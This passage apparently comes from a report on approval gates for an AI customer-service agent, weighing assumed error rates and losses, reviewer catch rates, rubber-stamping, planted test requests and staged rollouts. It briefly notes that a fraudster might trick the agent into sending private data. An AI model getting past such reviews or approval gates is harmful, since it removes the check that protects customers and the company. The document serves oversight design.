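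Some companies with coding agents have set similar limits. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineering manager at Garner Health who doesn't let the classifier approve emails or Slack messages to other people. An engineer at Gusto turns off automatic review and checks each call himself when he works on live infrastructure. Anthropic published these accounts to promote the classifier, so they show only what a few satisfied customers do. A customer-service agent, unlike a coding agent, can't hold every message for approval, because writing messages is most of its job.

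The company should set these levels instead of leaving them to each employee. In Wu and colleagues' survey, differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in how much autonomy they gave their agents, while the type of work explained only 2.1%.

### Comparing requests and losses

Every number in the next table is an assumption. The 0.2% chance of a mistake comes from the earlier example of customers with the same name. The 2% chance applies where a fraudster might try to trick the agent, or where the agent might send private details to the wrong person.

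| Action | Assumed number per 1,000 actions | Assumed chance of a mistake, p | Assumed loss per mistake, H | Expected loss without approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | 700 | 0.2% | $0 | $0 |
| Refund $40 | 90 | 0.2% | $40 | $7.20 |
| Refund $900 | 4 | 2% | $900 | $72.00 |
| Order a $700 replacement | 10 | 0.2% | $50 | $1.00 |
| Reply to the customer who opened the case | 190 | 0.2% | $20 | $7.60 |
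| Email one other person | 4 | 2% | $1,000 | $80.00 |
| Change a payout account | 1 | 2% | $3,000 | $60.00 |
| Email all customers | 0.1 | 0.2% | $20,000 | $4.00 |
| Delete an account | 0.8 | 0.2% | $50 | $0.08 |
| Export customer data | 0.1 | 2% | $50,000 | $100.00 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | | | **$331.88** |

At a catch rate of 13.6%, requiring approval for a $900 refund prevents an average loss of 0.02 × $900 × 0.136, or $2.45, which is slightly more than the $2 it costs to ask. Requiring approval for a $40 refund would prevent an average loss of about 11 cents.

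The comparison below also assumes that each approval costs $2 and that two people reading the same request catch no more than one would. Under the combined rule, staff make the exports themselves at an assumed $20 each, and the estimate leaves out any mistakes they make. It also leaves out any benefit from delaying payouts. The catch rates are 13.6%, from Anthropic's testers, and 60%, close to the rate in Yan's experiment.

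| Rule, per 1,000 actions | Approval requests | Expected loss at 13.6% | Expected loss at 60% | Cost of staff time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No approvals | 0 | $332 | $332 | $0 |
| Amount only | 14 | $322 | $288 | $28 |
| The matrix without exceptions | 289 | $287 | $133 | $579 |
| Combined | 9 | $203 | $102 | $20 |

At the lower catch rate, the amount-only rule costs $28 in staff time to prevent about $10 of losses. Ten of its 14 requests concern replacements that staff could cancel anyway. The matrix without exceptions prevents more losses, but with 289 requests the reviewers' catch rate would probably fall well below 13.6%.

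The combined rule has the lowest expected loss and produces fewer requests than the amount-only rule. But with inattentive reviewers, $100 of the $119 difference in expected loss between the two rules comes from refusing exports. If the company kept its amount-only rule and also banned exports, its expected loss would be about $222, not much more than the $203 under the combined rule. With a 60% catch rate, those losses would be $188 and $102. So the company should ban exports first, then find out whether its reviewers are attentive enough to justify the rest of the combined rule.

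The results also depend heavily on the 2% chance of a mistake. If the true chance were 0.2% for every action, a reviewer with a 13.6% catch rate would be worth asking only about the email to all customers. The combined design's delay on payouts would still be useful, because it costs little and doesn't rely on the reviewer.

Expected losses also hide repeated mistakes, but the daily cap limits wrong $40 refunds to $5,000 a day.

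### Checking the design

An auditor should ask for evidence behind each number, starting with evidence that deletions can be undone. Once a month, somebody could delete a test account through the agent's tool without warning the staff who normally restore accounts. The drill should record how long the staff took to notice and whether the restore worked. If they noticed only on day 35, the 30-day restore window would already have closed, and the $50 loss assumed for deletions would be too low.

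The company can measure the catch rate by planting dangerous requests, as Anthropic's vendor did. These should resemble mistakes the agent could plausibly make, such as a payout change with two digits swapped, and some should come at the end of a long shift. The gate must discard them even if the reviewer approves. If reviewers catch 20 of 50, the catch rate is 40%, with a plausible range of about 28% to 54%. If the company stops planting requests after an audit, the catch rate may fall because reviewers will see dangerous requests less often.

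Reviewers' confidence is a poor substitute for this test. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) observed 36 people overseeing agents' work. The participants ran tests and inspected the results, but never produced the evidence that would have revealed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident across tasks, although their success at finding defects varied substantially.

IMDA recommends tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions, and how long they take, because a low override rate or a short response time may be a sign of rubber-stamping. For example, a reviewer who approves a payout change in four seconds hasn't had time to phone the seller. IMDA also suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from their colleagues'.

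The override rate is harder to interpret because it also depends on how often the agent is wrong. Suppose this agent takes 1,000 actions a day, which gives reviewers about 200 requests in a working month. If 2% of those are bad, a reviewer who catches 13.6% of them will refuse about one every two months, and one who catches 60% will refuse two or three a month. It would take many months of override rates to distinguish the two reviewers, whereas 50 planted requests should be enough.

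The auditor should also check who the reviewers are. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends rotating people between tasks and choosing reviewers who don't benefit from approving the agent's work. A support manager who gets a bonus for closing cases quickly shouldn't approve $900 refunds.

Near misses help estimate p. These include calls the gate refused, requests reviewers rejected, payouts sellers stopped during the delay, and deletions staff reversed. Each one counts as a mistake even if it cost nothing. The company should also check a random sample of actions that nobody reviewed, because its list of near misses includes only mistakes that somebody noticed. If it finds no mistakes in 1,500 sampled replies, it can be reasonably confident that p for replies is below 0.2%. Sampling requires a log of the agent's actions, which only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues'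 survey said they kept or audited.

The company can use the same arithmetic to work out how much evidence it needs before it stops asking about an action. For emails to people other than the customer, H is $1,000. With a catch rate of 60%, asking costs more than it saves when p is below 2/(1,000 × 0.6), or about 0.33%. To show that p is that low, the company needs about 900 such emails in a row without a mistake, which would take 225 days at four a day. For the email to all customers, it would need 18,000 mailings in a row without a mistake, which would take nearly 500 years at one every ten days.

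A company therefore can't wait for a clean record before widening the agent's authority over rare, serious actions. It has to reduce the possible loss instead. For example, the agent could send a mailing to 50 customers first, and the gate could hold the rest until someone has read the replies.

This calculation makes removing the reviewer look easier to justify when the reviewing is worse. If the catch rate is only 13.6%, asking about those emails is no longer worthwhile once p falls to about 1.5%, and 204 correct emails would be enough to justify removing the approval. The company should try to improve the review or replace it with a better check before removing an approval for this reason.

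When the company widens the agent's authority, it should change one action at a time and decide in advance what would make it reverse the change, such as one wrong payout or two near misses in a month. IMDA recommends a gradual rollout with continuous monitoring, and warns that a small change to one agent can affect others connected to it. A new model or search tool can change p, so the company should restart its count for every action the change affects.
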